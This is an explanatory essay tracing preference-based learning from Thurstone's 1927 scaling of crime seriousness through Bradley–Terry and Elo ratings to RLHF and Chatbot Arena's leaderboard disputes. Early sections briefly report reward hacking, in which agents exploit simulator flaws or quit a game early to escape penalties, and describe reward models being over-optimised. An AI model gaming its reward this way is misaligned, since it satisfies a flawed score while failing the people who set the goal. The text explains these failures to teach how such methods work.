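# Where learning from human preference comparisons came from: psychometrics, search and recommendation, and robotics

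## Learning a score from comparisons and then optimising it

Learning from human preference comparisons is a way of training a computer system when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. A person looks at two examples of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A program uses many such choices to fit a numerical score that predicts them, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour that scores highly. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became famous when the chatbot ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as one of several stages in training current language models.

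Most of the parts are much older than that. Psychologists fitted scales to paired judgements in the 1920s, and chess organisations have long rated players from game results alone. Search engines, recommender systems and robots all learned from human choices before chatbots did. In 2017, AI safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind joined the parts to modern neural networks. Judging how much they inherited and how much they added requires knowing how the method works.

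### A task that is easy to recognise and hard to specify

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current situation and receives a number, called the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and the reward function supplies the reward. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run, and a clip is a short piece of a trajectory. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward along a trajectory.

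Sometimes the reward function is trivial to write. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, and after enough trials it settles on heating when the room is cold. One line of code is enough because people want a thermostat to keep the room at a certain temperature, which a thermometer can measure directly.

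OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the new method, describes training a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. Anyone can tell a backflip from a fall, but the simulator supplies only heights, angles and speeds, and the reward has to be a function of those. The post includes a reward function that OpenAI's researchers wrote by hand. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that starts at 1 and grows with the robot's height (weight 0.3), the work its joints are doing (0.1) and its backward speed (0.05). The function took two hours to write and produced a backflip, but the researchers thought it much less elegant than the one they got from comparisons. This is because the function has no term for landing well, and the only reason to prefer a weight of 0.3 to 0.5 is that the result looked acceptable.

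A reward formula that only approximates the aim can cause worse problems than an inelegant flip, because the agent may find some other behaviour that earns more reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases in which agents exploited flaws in a physics simulator or left a game early to escape its penalties.

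Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from a person's demonstration of the task. But nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of a one-legged robot, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give machines of very non-human shape as a reason to use a different method. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a system that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

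A person could instead watch the agent and reward it directly, but this would take too long. The backflipping robot in OpenAI's experiment accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, and harder tasks need thousands. The human evaluator spent less than an hour and gave about 900 answers. A score fitted to those answers can reward the agent when the person is not there.

### The method in three steps

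The first step is to collect comparisons. The robot moves at random, a program cuts clips from its trajectories, and a person says which of two clips is closer to a backflip. A comparison is a judgement of which of two items is better, whereas an absolute rating is a number or grade given to one item on its own, as when a teacher marks an essay 14 out of 20. The difference matters most when both items are bad. Early in training, neither clip looks like a backflip, so a rating would put both at the bottom of the scale. A comparison still records that a clip where the robot tips backwards a little is better than one where it falls forwards. Lambert makes a similar point about text, where the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative.

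The form of a person's judgement does not always show whether it is a comparison or a rating. Lambert describes projects in which people mark their preference on an eight-point scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better". They give a number, but they are comparing two answers, and the training usually keeps only which one they preferred. Some other datasets contain grades given to single answers, which their makers then turn into pairs by matching a higher-graded answer with a lower-graded one. These pairs look like comparisons but carry over any inconsistency in how people used the grades.

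Nobody observes a clip's backflip quality directly, but the method assumes that each clip has a latent score, and that the difference between two clips' scores governs how often people prefer one to the other. The curve that turns this difference into a probability is called the link function. With the most common choice, the S-shaped logistic curve, equal scores give each clip an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one unit gives the higher-scoring clip a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of three units about 95 per cent. The probability never reaches 100 per cent, so the model allows for judges who are sometimes careless or inconsistent. It also depends on that inconsistency to estimate how far apart the scores are. If people prefer clip A to clip B seven times in ten, the three dissenting answers show that the two clips are close. Fitting the score means adjusting the numbers to make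 the answers people gave as probable as possible.

Comparisons therefore fix only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score changes none of the predictions, a point that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give some emphasis in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians. The scores have no natural zero, so they can rank one flip above another but can't show whether either is good.

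The program computes the score from features of the item, such as the position and speed of each joint, using a formula with adjustable parameters. It fits the parameters to the clips that people compared, then uses the same formula to score everything else, including the many moments in the robot's 70 hours that no person will judge. Liu and colleagues show that if the score is a weighted sum of features, finding the weights is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the differences between the two items' features. Today the formula is usually a neural network. A reward function learned from human judgements in this way is called a reward model.

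Finally, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, using the reward model in place of a hand-written reward function. Until this step, the score only described what people prefer. Now it is the target of training, so its errors affect what the policy learns. A reward model can predict judgements well on the clips that people saw and still be wrong about behaviour that nobody has seen. Training moves the policy towards high scores, including those that are high by mistake. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

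*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's account of the joint work, traces the problem to human feedback stopping too early. The agent keeps exploring, so the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations on which it has no feedback, and it may overestimate them. The remedy is to show people new clips from the current policy, refit the score, and resume training. OpenAI trained its robot this way, asking new questions throughout training and favouring pairs on which the reward model was most uncertain.

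### Six ingredients

This method is better understood as six ingredients than as a single thing, because earlier practices often had only some of them.

1. Comparisons as data. The raw material consists of judgements about which item is better. A person may give them when asked, or someone may infer them from behaviour such as clicks and viewing time, which is called implicit feedback.
2. A latent score with noise. There is an explicit model in which differences between unobserved numbers make some outcomes more likely than others. Counting wins is not enough, since a count takes no account of how strong the opposition was.
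3. A score computed from features. The score extends to items that nobody has judged. A chess rating does not have this property: it belongs to one player, and a newcomer has to play before anyone can work out a rating for them.
4. Query selection. Someone, or some program, chooses which pair to show next so that the answer teaches as much as possible.
5. A policy optimised against the score. The score goes beyond describing or sorting existing items and shapes a system that produces new behaviour.
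6. Fresh judgements as the policy changes. People go on judging the output of the current system, and the score changes with their answers.

Query selection and fresh judgements are separate techniques, though both concern which questions people answer. A researcher can choose questions cleverly from a fixed stock of old clips, or draw them at random from new ones. Christiano and colleagues tested the two techniques separately and found that their form of query selection impaired performance on some tasks, while doing without fresh judgements led to bizarre behaviour. The protection against over-optimisation comes from fresh judgements, not from query selection.

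Several of the six ingredients also come in degrees, so a yes or no for each will sometimes mislead. A score computed from a few features an engineer picked by hand and a neural network that works from the raw pixels of a video game both satisfy the third item on the list, but they differ greatly in what they can represent and probably in how they fail. The rule a search engine uses to order its results is a policy in a limited sense, because it chooses what to display, but it does not have to plan a sequence of movements in which each one changes the next situation.

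### Old parts at larger scale, or something more?

Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 work was motivated by safety, write that others had considered the basic approach before. They describe their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policy. OpenAI likewise says in its post that machine learning with human feedback had been explored before.

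The same post also gives a reason for the work unrelated to scale. It presents the method as a step towards removing the need for people to write goal functions, which it says can lead to undesirable or dangerous behaviour if they are even slightly wrong. This motive seems to matter even though it adds no component to the method. Someone who fears that a system will satisfy its goal as written but not as intended has a reason to look for failures that someone who only wants a working robot might patch without investigating. Scale may matter too, because old parts can behave differently when they run together in a powerful system. So "something more" could mean a new ingredient, which is easier to check for, or new knowledge of how the familiar ingredients go wrong in combination.

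An earlier work is a documented source, rather than a mere resemblance, if there is evidence that later authors drew on it. The best evidence is usually what they wrote. Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that their method of eliciting feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. They credit their model of human choice to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. These are all documented sources. Christiano and colleagues also compare their scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, but they call them "analogous", and an analogy offered to help the reader is weaker evidence that they drew on the earlier work.

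The list of references does not include Louis Thurstone, the psychologist who gave paired comparisons a statistical basis in the 1920s, or any work on ranking search results or recommending products. These may still have had some influence, because authors can learn ideas through textbooks and intermediate papers, and they do not cite everything they know. But a claim of influence would need other evidence.

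The names of these methods are a poor guide to where they came from. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper now cited as a founding work of RLHF used an older term, preference-based reinforcement learning, which means reinforcement learning that uses comparisons or rankings of behaviour instead of a given numerical reward. The label RLHF came several years later. Their survey also reports that two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The groups' methods were similar because they faced the same problem. Since this can happen within one field in the same year, the similarity between a robot's reward model and a psychologist's scale from 1927 is, on its own, weak evidence that one came from the other.

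## Thurstone's measurement of the seriousness of crimes, 1927

The idea of a latent score with noise grew out of psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical quantities such as weight and brightness to what people perceive. As Dzhafarov and Colonius recount, the German physiologist Ernst Weber was asking people to compare pairs of weights in the 1840s. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference a person can detect is a constant fraction of the starting weight. Someone who can tell 102 grams from 100 grams three times in four should do equally well with 204 and 200.

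Gustav Fechner turned such experiments into a programme of measurement. According to Classics in the History of Psychology, he had the idea in October 1850 and published the results ten years later. In one of his methods, described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, a person repeatedly lifts two weights and says each time which is heavier. Fechner used the normal (bell-shaped) curve to convert the share of right answers into a measure of how well that person can tell weights apart. *Rediscovering the Past*, an article in Psychological Science, credits him with the first theory of mental judgement to apply normally distributed errors to human discrimination. The link between noisy perception and inconsistent answers is therefore much older than Louis Thurstone's work of 1927.

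Thurstone taught these methods at the University of Chicago and found experiments with lifted weights dull. As he recalls in *The Measurement of Value*, he began asking students which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, or which of two offences was more serious. He then spent many months finding a theory that fit the proportions of students making each choice, well enough to reconstruct any proportion erased from the table.

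Fechner knew how heavy his weights were and wanted to know how precisely people perceived them. Thurstone had no physical measure of a crime's seriousness, so he also had to infer where each crime fell on the scale from the pattern of answers. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he points out that his proportions count similar judgements rather than correct ones, because there is no physical measurement to check them against.

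### The law of comparative judgment

Thurstone begins *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* with a hypothetical example in which 90 per cent of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and 55 per cent call B worse than crime C. He concludes that A and B are much further apart in seriousness than B and C. The law of comparative judgment gives a way to calculate how much further.

When one person judges the same pair of offences repeatedly, each offence seems a little worse on some occasions and a little milder on others. Thurstone assumes that these impressions follow a normal curve around the offence's average seriousness for that person, which is its latent score. On each occasion, the person picks whichever offence seems worse at the time.

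The difference between two such impressions also follows a normal curve, centred on the true difference between the two scores, S₁ − S₂. Its standard deviation depends on the standard deviations of the two impressions, σ₁ and σ₂, and on the correlation r between their errors. Thurstone illustrates a positive correlation with a judge in a generous mood, who thinks better of both handwriting samples.

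The person picks the first offence whenever the perceived difference is above zero. The share of such choices is therefore the area of the curve to the right of zero, and this depends only on how many standard deviations the centre lies from zero. Thurstone could look up that number, the normal deviate z, in a printed table. An even split gives 0, a 55 per cent majority gives 0.13, and a 90 per cent majority gives 1.28. Multiplying by the spread turns the deviate into a distance:

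S₁ − S₂ = z × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

If the spread is the same for both pairs, A is about ten times as far from B as B is from C. The link function is the cumulative normal curve. Replacing it with the very similar logistic curve gives the Bradley–Terry model.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone says that for a single observer he does not assume the fluctuations are normal, because he defines the psychological scale as whatever spacing makes them normal. The definition can still fail a test, because the same spacing has to work for neighbouring items, and a spacing that makes the fluctuations normal for one item may not make them normal for the next.

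The full equation has too many unknowns to solve, since every new pair adds another unknown correlation. Thurstone set out five cases, each with its own assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that the errors are uncorrelated and every item has the same spread. If the spread of the perceived difference is the unit of length, the square root becomes 1 and the distance is z. Thurstone notes that Edward Thorndike had already scaled handwriting samples this way but had not given the theory behind it.

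Case V gives wrong distances when the spreads differ. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens, A, B and C, each with an error one and a half times as large as the one before. People prefer B to A 71 per cent of the time, and C to B just as often, so Case V would space the three evenly. The gap between B and C is actually one and a half times the gap between A and B, but the larger errors keep the preference rate the same. Thurstone thought Case V suitable only for rather coarse scaling, and in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* he later proposed a criterion for choosing between equal and unequal spreads.

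### Nineteen offences and 266 students

Thurstone listed 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, and paired each with every other, which made 171 pairs. He gave the pairs to 266 students at the University of Chicago and asked them to underline the more serious offence in each, even if they had to guess. Some students in a preliminary trial had not understood some of the terms, so he supplied definitions. No pair had more than five missing answers.

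Of the students, 75.4 per cent thought forgery worse than bootlegging. The corresponding normal deviate is about 0.69, so this comparison alone puts forgery 0.69 units above bootlegging. Comparisons with the other 17 offences also provide evidence about that distance. For example, if students judge forgery worse than larceny by a wider margin than they judge bootlegging worse than larceny, this is indirect evidence that forgery is worse than bootlegging. Thurstone combined all the evidence by averaging each offence's deviates against the others, and then set vagrancy, which had the lowest average, at zero. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, explain that the statistician Frederick Mosteller later justified this shortcut by showing that the averages are the scores whose differences best fit all the pairwise distances by least squares.

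Thurstone found the scores with Case V, which assumes equal spread, because the full calculation was, he wrote, "prohibitive and unwieldy". To check them, he dropped that assumption and estimated a separate error for each offence. Seduction had a score of 2.273 and an error of 0.438, and forgery had a score of 1.562 and an error of 0.613. Dividing the gap between the scores, 0.711, by the combined error, 0.753, gives a deviate of 0.94, which predicts that 83 per cent of students would call seduction worse. The actual figure was 82 per cent.

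The match is less impressive than it looks. If the errors are assumed to be equal, as Thurstone assumed when he calculated the scores, the same gap predicts only 76 per cent. The improvement comes from error estimates that he fitted to the same table he was predicting. Even then, the predictions for other pairs were off by as much as 8 or 9 percentage points. A harder test would have been to predict entries he had left out of the calculation, which is the standard he remembered setting himself. Still, the model reproduces 171 proportions fairly well with only 36 adjustable numbers.

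Thurstone's model can also fit well when the data contain no real preferences. Revelle, in the documentation for a program that fits the model, generates random rankings and gets a practically perfect fit. This is probably because random judges split nearly evenly on every pair, and the model predicts even splits when every item has the same score. This doesn't explain Thurstone's result, because his students had strong and shared opinions on many pairs.

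When students compared homicide and rape directly, 56 per cent chose homicide as the more serious, yet rape came out higher on the scale because it did better against the other offences. A model with a single score per offence cannot reproduce both results, whatever errors it assumes, because it always predicts a majority for the offence with the higher score. Thurstone suggested that the discrepancy might be due to unreliable data. This is plausible, because if opinion were evenly divided, a sample of 266 would produce a majority this large about one time in twenty. Case V's assumption of equal spread is another possible cause, because it exaggerates the lead of an offence on which judgements vary little.

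### Treating a crowd as one judge

The derivation is for one person who judges the same pair hundreds of times, but Thurstone had 266 people judge each pair once. He called this "a weak point in the argument", and he had to assume that opinions about each offence cluster around a group average.

Suppose that three quarters of a group judge forgery more serious than bootlegging. Everyone may find forgery slightly worse but waver from day to day, or three quarters may always choose forgery and the rest always choose bootlegging. Because the proportion is the same, Thurstone's method gives the same distance between the two crimes in both cases. That distance describes something the judges share in the first case, but mostly the relative size of two camps in the second.

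Thurstone knew of this danger. He wrote in the law paper that the assumption was safe if the group was "not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of an item. In the crimes paper, he defended the assumption by noting that the predicted proportions matched the observed ones. But group proportions can match well even if individuals disagree about what they are comparing.

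In *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, Borg (1988) had 80 students judge all pairs of ten offences. Thurstone's model fitted the averages very well, and the scale resembled the older ones. But when Borg looked at individuals, he found that 69 per cent of the averaged data came from mixing distinct subgroups, whose members sorted the offences into sets that they did not regard as comparable in seriousness. He concluded that the scale expresses a regularity of the population that need not exist in any one person's mind.

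Thurstone later came to a similar view. In his recollections, he says that how much people in a group like some things, such as oysters or artichokes, is almost certainly not normally distributed. He proposed having each person repeat their judgements, scaling the items from each person's own inconsistency, and then looking at how the group's opinions were distributed. This takes far more answers per person, which may be why people who build reward models for chatbots also usually pool their judges' answers.

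### Seriousness as judged

Thurstone also concedes at the outset that his scale measures seriousness as the students judged it, and that their judgements might be quite wrong by some objective standard. For instance, all four sex offences on his list ranked above every property offence. This is a finding about Chicago students in the 1920s, and he doesn't offer it as a guide to sentencing.

Gorsuch (1938), in *A Scale of Seriousness of Crimes*, applied Thurstone's method to 16 offences to grade prisoners' records. He sent questionnaires to 158 people, mainly professionals such as psychologists, clergymen and judges, and 80 returned them. Another 13 sent criticisms instead. Many felt unable or unwilling to compare crimes in the abstract, without the details of a case. Gorsuch replied that a criminal record seldom contains more detail than his questionnaire did, yet someone has to judge it.

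Gorsuch then added up the scores of each man's past offences. Burglary counted 3.46 and larceny 2.95, so a man with one conviction for each scored 6.41, more than the 5.24 for a single homicide. But Gorsuch chose the zero point himself, because the judges' comparisons don't determine one. If he had followed Thurstone and put the least serious offence at zero, every offence's score would drop by 1.38. The homicide would then count 3.86 and the burglary and larceny together 3.65, which reverses the ranking of the two men. His choice of zero also helps to explain why his index correlated at 0.93 with the number of convictions, since most offences scored around 3 and adding up their scores was close to counting them.

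### The scale over time

Thurstone soon used the method to measure changes in attitude. In 1929, 240 schoolchildren in a small Illinois town compared 13 offences before and after watching *Street of Chance*, a film about a gambler. He reports in *Influence of Motion Pictures on Children's Attitudes* that the children judged gambling much more serious after the film, while the other offences barely changed position on the scale. The whole scale also shrank by about 5 per cent the second time, which Thurstone attributed to boredom. His unit of length is the judges' inconsistency, so when they grow careless, every distance looks shorter, even if nobody has changed their mind. He corrected for this by stretching the second scale to match the first.

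*Thurstone's Measurement of Social Values Revisited Forty Years Later* (Coombs, 1967) is the best-known repetition of the crimes study. *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons* (Trynes, 1993) reviews it along with several others. American students in 1966 largely agreed with Thurstone's students on the order of the offences, but they thought sex offences other than rape were less serious relative to the rest. Rape fell to second place and stayed there in studies of the 1970s and 1980s. Women judged crimes against people and property as relatively more serious than men did. A single scale for both sexes does not show this difference.

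About seventy years after the original study, Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the same 171 pairs and definitions to 260 college students. He calls the similarity of the two scales remarkable, but the correlation was only 0.51, so one set of scores accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. The clearest difference was bootlegging, which had seemed much worse during Prohibition. The method produced a scale both times, but the scale depended on who answered and when.

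Trynes also had trouble with unanimous answers when she scaled ten crimes, from murder to cannabis possession, with 78 students and soldiers in New Zealand. The judges agreed completely or almost completely on many pairs, and Thurstone's calculation fails when a verdict is unanimous because the normal deviate is infinite. Trynes used a version of Case V that leaves such pairs out. Tsukida and Gupta instead recommend maximum likelihood, which keeps them by finding the scores that make all the answers together most probable. Researchers still build these scales. For example, Shao and Crano (2026) presented one for nine offences in *Measuring Perceptions of Crime Severity*, based on the answers of 227 people.

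### Two of the six ingredients

Thurstone's experiment had comparisons as data and a latent score with noise, both in fully developed form, but none of the other four ingredients. Each of the 19 offences had its own score, and there was no way to compute a score for a twentieth from its description. Every student judged every pair, so there was no query selection. This was practical for 19 offences, which make 171 pairs, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of offences, and 38 offences would need 703.

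Thurstone also did not optimise a policy against the scale, so there was no changing behaviour on which to collect new judgements. The film study did ask the same children twice, but the list of offences stayed the same and only the children's opinions changed. Because no policy was being optimised for high scores, an error in the score for forgery misstated only the seriousness of forgery.

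## The Bradley–Terry model and Elo ratings

Thurstone's students each judged every pair of offences, but chess players rarely all play one another. Two strong players may never meet, and their opponents may differ greatly in strength. In the late 1920s, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked on how to score chess tournaments and arrived at the formula now known as the Bradley–Terry model.

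The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). The psychologist Duncan Luce derived it again in 1959 from an assumption about how people choose.

### One formula in two forms

The model gives each item a positive number π, its strength. The probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

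P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. The logarithm of the strength, λ = ln π, is the latent score. In terms of scores, the same formula becomes the logistic curve:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(λ_A − λ_B))

The odds of A beating B are π_A / π_B, so odds multiply along a chain of opponents. Suppose A beats B 8 times in 10, which is odds of 4 to 1, and B beats C 7 times in 10, which is odds of 7 to 3. The odds of A beating C are then 28 to 3, so A should win about 90 per cent of the time, even if the two have never played.

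A 1983 argument by Thomas Jech, retold by Hamilton and colleagues, helps explain this by comparing A and C through their results against B. If A beats B and B beats C, Jech counts a win for A over C, which has probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If C beats B and B beats A, he counts a win for C, which has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. He ignores all other results. The odds in A's favour are again 28 to 3, or about a 90 per cent chance of winning. Jech claimed that this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament. Hamilton and colleagues find that a little bold, and reasonably so, because ignoring the other 38 per cent of cases is itself a choice. Thurstone's normal curve predicts 91 per cent from the same two results.

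Luce started from choices among any number of options. His choice axiom holds that the odds between two options stay the same regardless of the other options. If customers at a café order tea half the time, coffee a third and juice a sixth, the axiom predicts that when the juice runs out, tea and coffee will still sell in the ratio 3 to 2. It follows that each option has a fixed strength (here 3, 2 and 1), and that a choice between two options follows the Bradley–Terry formula. Luce accepted that the axiom might fail for complex choices that people make in stages. A second, almost identical coffee would probably take customers from the first coffee, but the axiom predicts that it would take the same proportion of customers from tea.

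A third derivation changes one assumption in Thurstone's model, that the errors in people's impressions follow a normal curve. If they instead follow the Gumbel distribution, which is lopsided with a long upper tail, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for why either might occur, which assumes that an impression arises from a large number of small stimuli. If the mind averages the stimuli, the impression follows a normal curve, but if it registers only the strongest, the impression typically follows a Gumbel curve. This argument doesn't show which model is right for chess players or essays, and the fitted results are usually too similar to tell from the data. The Bradley–Terry model is easier to calculate with, which may be enough to explain its popularity.

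### Fitting the scores

The usual way to find the strengths is maximum likelihood. In practice, the fit maximises the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the actual results. Zermelo's method for doing this, which Han, Lu and Xu (2026) analyse in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, starts from a guess and repeatedly applies one rule:

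new π_i = (wins by i) ÷ Σ_j [(games between i and j) / (π_i + π_j)]

In the example, A has 8 wins, B has 2 + 7 = 9, and C has 3. If every strength starts at 1, the first pass gives 1.6 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.6 for C. B has more wins than A but ranks below it because B played twice as many games. Further passes bring the strengths towards the ratio 28 : 7 : 3, where the rule no longer changes them. At that point, the number of wins the model predicts for each player equals their actual number. The method can be slow, so Han and colleagues study a faster variant, which can fail to converge if it updates all the strengths at once instead of one after another.

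Strengths of 56, 14 and 6 fit exactly as well as 28, 7 and 3 because the formula depends only on their ratios. As on Thurstone's scale, only differences between scores are meaningful, so fixing their values requires a convention, such as making the strengths multiply to 1. A rating of 1600 is therefore meaningful only relative to the ratings of other players in the same pool.

Some sets of results do not determine even the differences. If two chess clubs never play each other, their games can be used to rank the members within each club but not to estimate the gap between the clubs. If a newcomer has played and won every game, raising the newcomer's strength always makes the results more probable, so the best estimate is infinite. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the model can be fitted only if, however one divides the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item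 in the other. Maximum likelihood can therefore handle unanimous pairs, which Thurstone's calculation could not, but only if other results connect the items in both directions.

### Elo's running update

Chess organisations want to revise ratings as games come in, and they expect players to improve or decline. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a system for this, which official chess rankings have used since the 1960s. Király and Qian (2017), in *Modelling Competitive Sports*, call its original form a heuristic rather than a proper statistical model, but say it is mathematically very close to Bradley–Terry.

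In the usual logistic version, player A has a rating R_A and an expected score against B of

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the game, the rating changes in proportion to the surprise:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much one game can change a rating. For a player rated 1600 against one rated 1400, the expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^−0.5), or about 0.76. If K is 20 and the favourite wins, the favourite gains 20 × 0.24 = 4.8 points and the opponent loses 4.8, so their ratings become 1604.8 and 1395.2. If the favourite is beaten, the favourite loses 15.2 points to the opponent, and the ratings become 1584.8 and 1415.2. If they draw, the favourite loses 5.2 points to the opponent.

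The expected-score formula is the Bradley–Terry model in different units. A gap of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so one unit of λ equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. Elo's update is also a small step towards the maximum-likelihood fit, because it moves A's score in the direction that makes the latest result more likely. If P is the predicted chance that A wins, a win adds ln P to the log-likelihood and a loss adds ln(1 − P). The slopes of these terms with respect to A's λ are 1 − P and −P. Both equal the actual result minus the expected one, S_A − E_A, and so does the slope for a draw if it counts as half a win and half a loss. Elo's rule multiplies this slope by K, and K = 20 corresponds to a multiplier of about 0.115 on the λ scale.

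Elo's rule updates the ratings after each game without revisiting earlier games, so the final ratings depend on the order of the results. Suppose two players start at 1500 with K = 20 and win one game each. The winner of the first game rises to 1510, then loses 10.6 points in the second and finishes slightly behind. A Bradley–Terry fit to both games gives them equal scores. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) describes the update's failure to converge as both a benefit and a drawback. The rating can follow a player who improves, but it never settles on the true score of a player whose skill stays the same. A larger K makes the ratings adapt faster but also makes them noisier.

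Reward models learn in much the same way. Liu and colleagues describe fitting them by gradient steps on small batches of comparisons, using the same logistic formula, but each step adjusts a neural network instead of two separate ratings.

### When preferences go round in a circle

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in seven of ten games. Every player has ten wins from twenty games, so a fitted Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and wrongly predicts an even split for every pair. Changing the link function would not help, because no single scale can place A above B, B above C and C above A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds around any cycle must multiply to 1, but here they multiply to (7/3)³, or about 12.7.

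A cycle also cannot be detected from the scores. Given how often each pair played, the fit depends only on each item's total number of wins. Hamilton and colleagues show that reversing a cycle, so that B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, leaves every total unchanged. The scores are therefore identical for a cycle, its reverse, and three evenly matched players, which can be distinguished only by the results for each pair.

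A cycle in a small set of results may be due to chance, or it may arise because items differ in more than one way. A chess player's style, for example, may trouble one opponent but suit another. Groups can also produce cycles even when every member is consistent. If a third of voters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Scores fitted to the pooled votes would be equal for all three answers, although no voter considers them equal.

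### Ranking chatbots by vote

In 2023, the research group LMSYS launched a website that rated language models with Elo, the system used to rate chess players. *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the first table of ratings, with Vicuna-13B on top at 1169. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper about the platform, describes the procedure. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models wrote them. The resulting score rates the chatbot as a whole, so it can't be used to grade a new answer as a reward model can.

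*Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces code from the site in which K is 4, so if a model rated 1600 beats one rated 1400 in a single vote, each rating moves by about one point. Even after adjusting K, LMSYS found the ratings too variable, and it began recalculating them over 1,000 random orderings of the votes. In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes, it switched to a Bradley–Terry fit. LMSYS explained that Elo's method suits chess, where games take place all over the world and players change over time, whereas LMSYS held every vote in one place and most models stay the same. The switch hardly altered the ranking, but it gave better estimates of how uncertain each score was.

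Because the new method assumes that a model doesn't change, LMSYS began to score different versions of the same product separately. OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023 scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which predicts that voters would prefer the older one 57 per cent of the time. LMSYS could not immediately tell whether users liked the March version better or whether the voters and opponents had changed after it left the site. LMSYS brought the March version back, and after about 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

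### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the rankings were unreliable, using data on 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of them disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. To work out who owned an anonymous model, they asked the model, a method they admit is approximate.

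A fitted score is the true score plus some luck, so the highest of several scores tends to be a lucky one. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena's reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, objects that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This is true, but ordinary noise is enough to inflate published scores, because a company that always publishes the higher of two noisy scores will, on average, publish one that is too high.

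The size of this effect is harder to settle. The margins were about 20 points either side, which implies a typical error of around 10. If voting stopped there, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, an amount the researchers chose. LMArena itself estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as visitors keep voting on the released model.

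Private versions usually differ in real ways too. Two variants of a larger Cohere model, for example, scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But choosing among 27 versions by their votes is a simple way of optimising against a score, and it selects for luck and the tastes of Arena's visitors as well as general quality. New votes correct for the luck but not the tastes, because they come from the same kind of visitor. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the operators skipped over the selective publishing in their first response, because he thought it was the most interesting part of the criticism.

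Companies can also train their models on the questions Arena visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. They trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0, 30 and 70 per cent Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, the copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of comparisons against a Llama model. The two copies trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the third on a general knowledge test. LMArena pointed out that a language model, not people, judged the ArenaHard answers. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data improves performance on Arena-style questions specifically, but it doesn't show how many places a company would gain on the real leaderboard.

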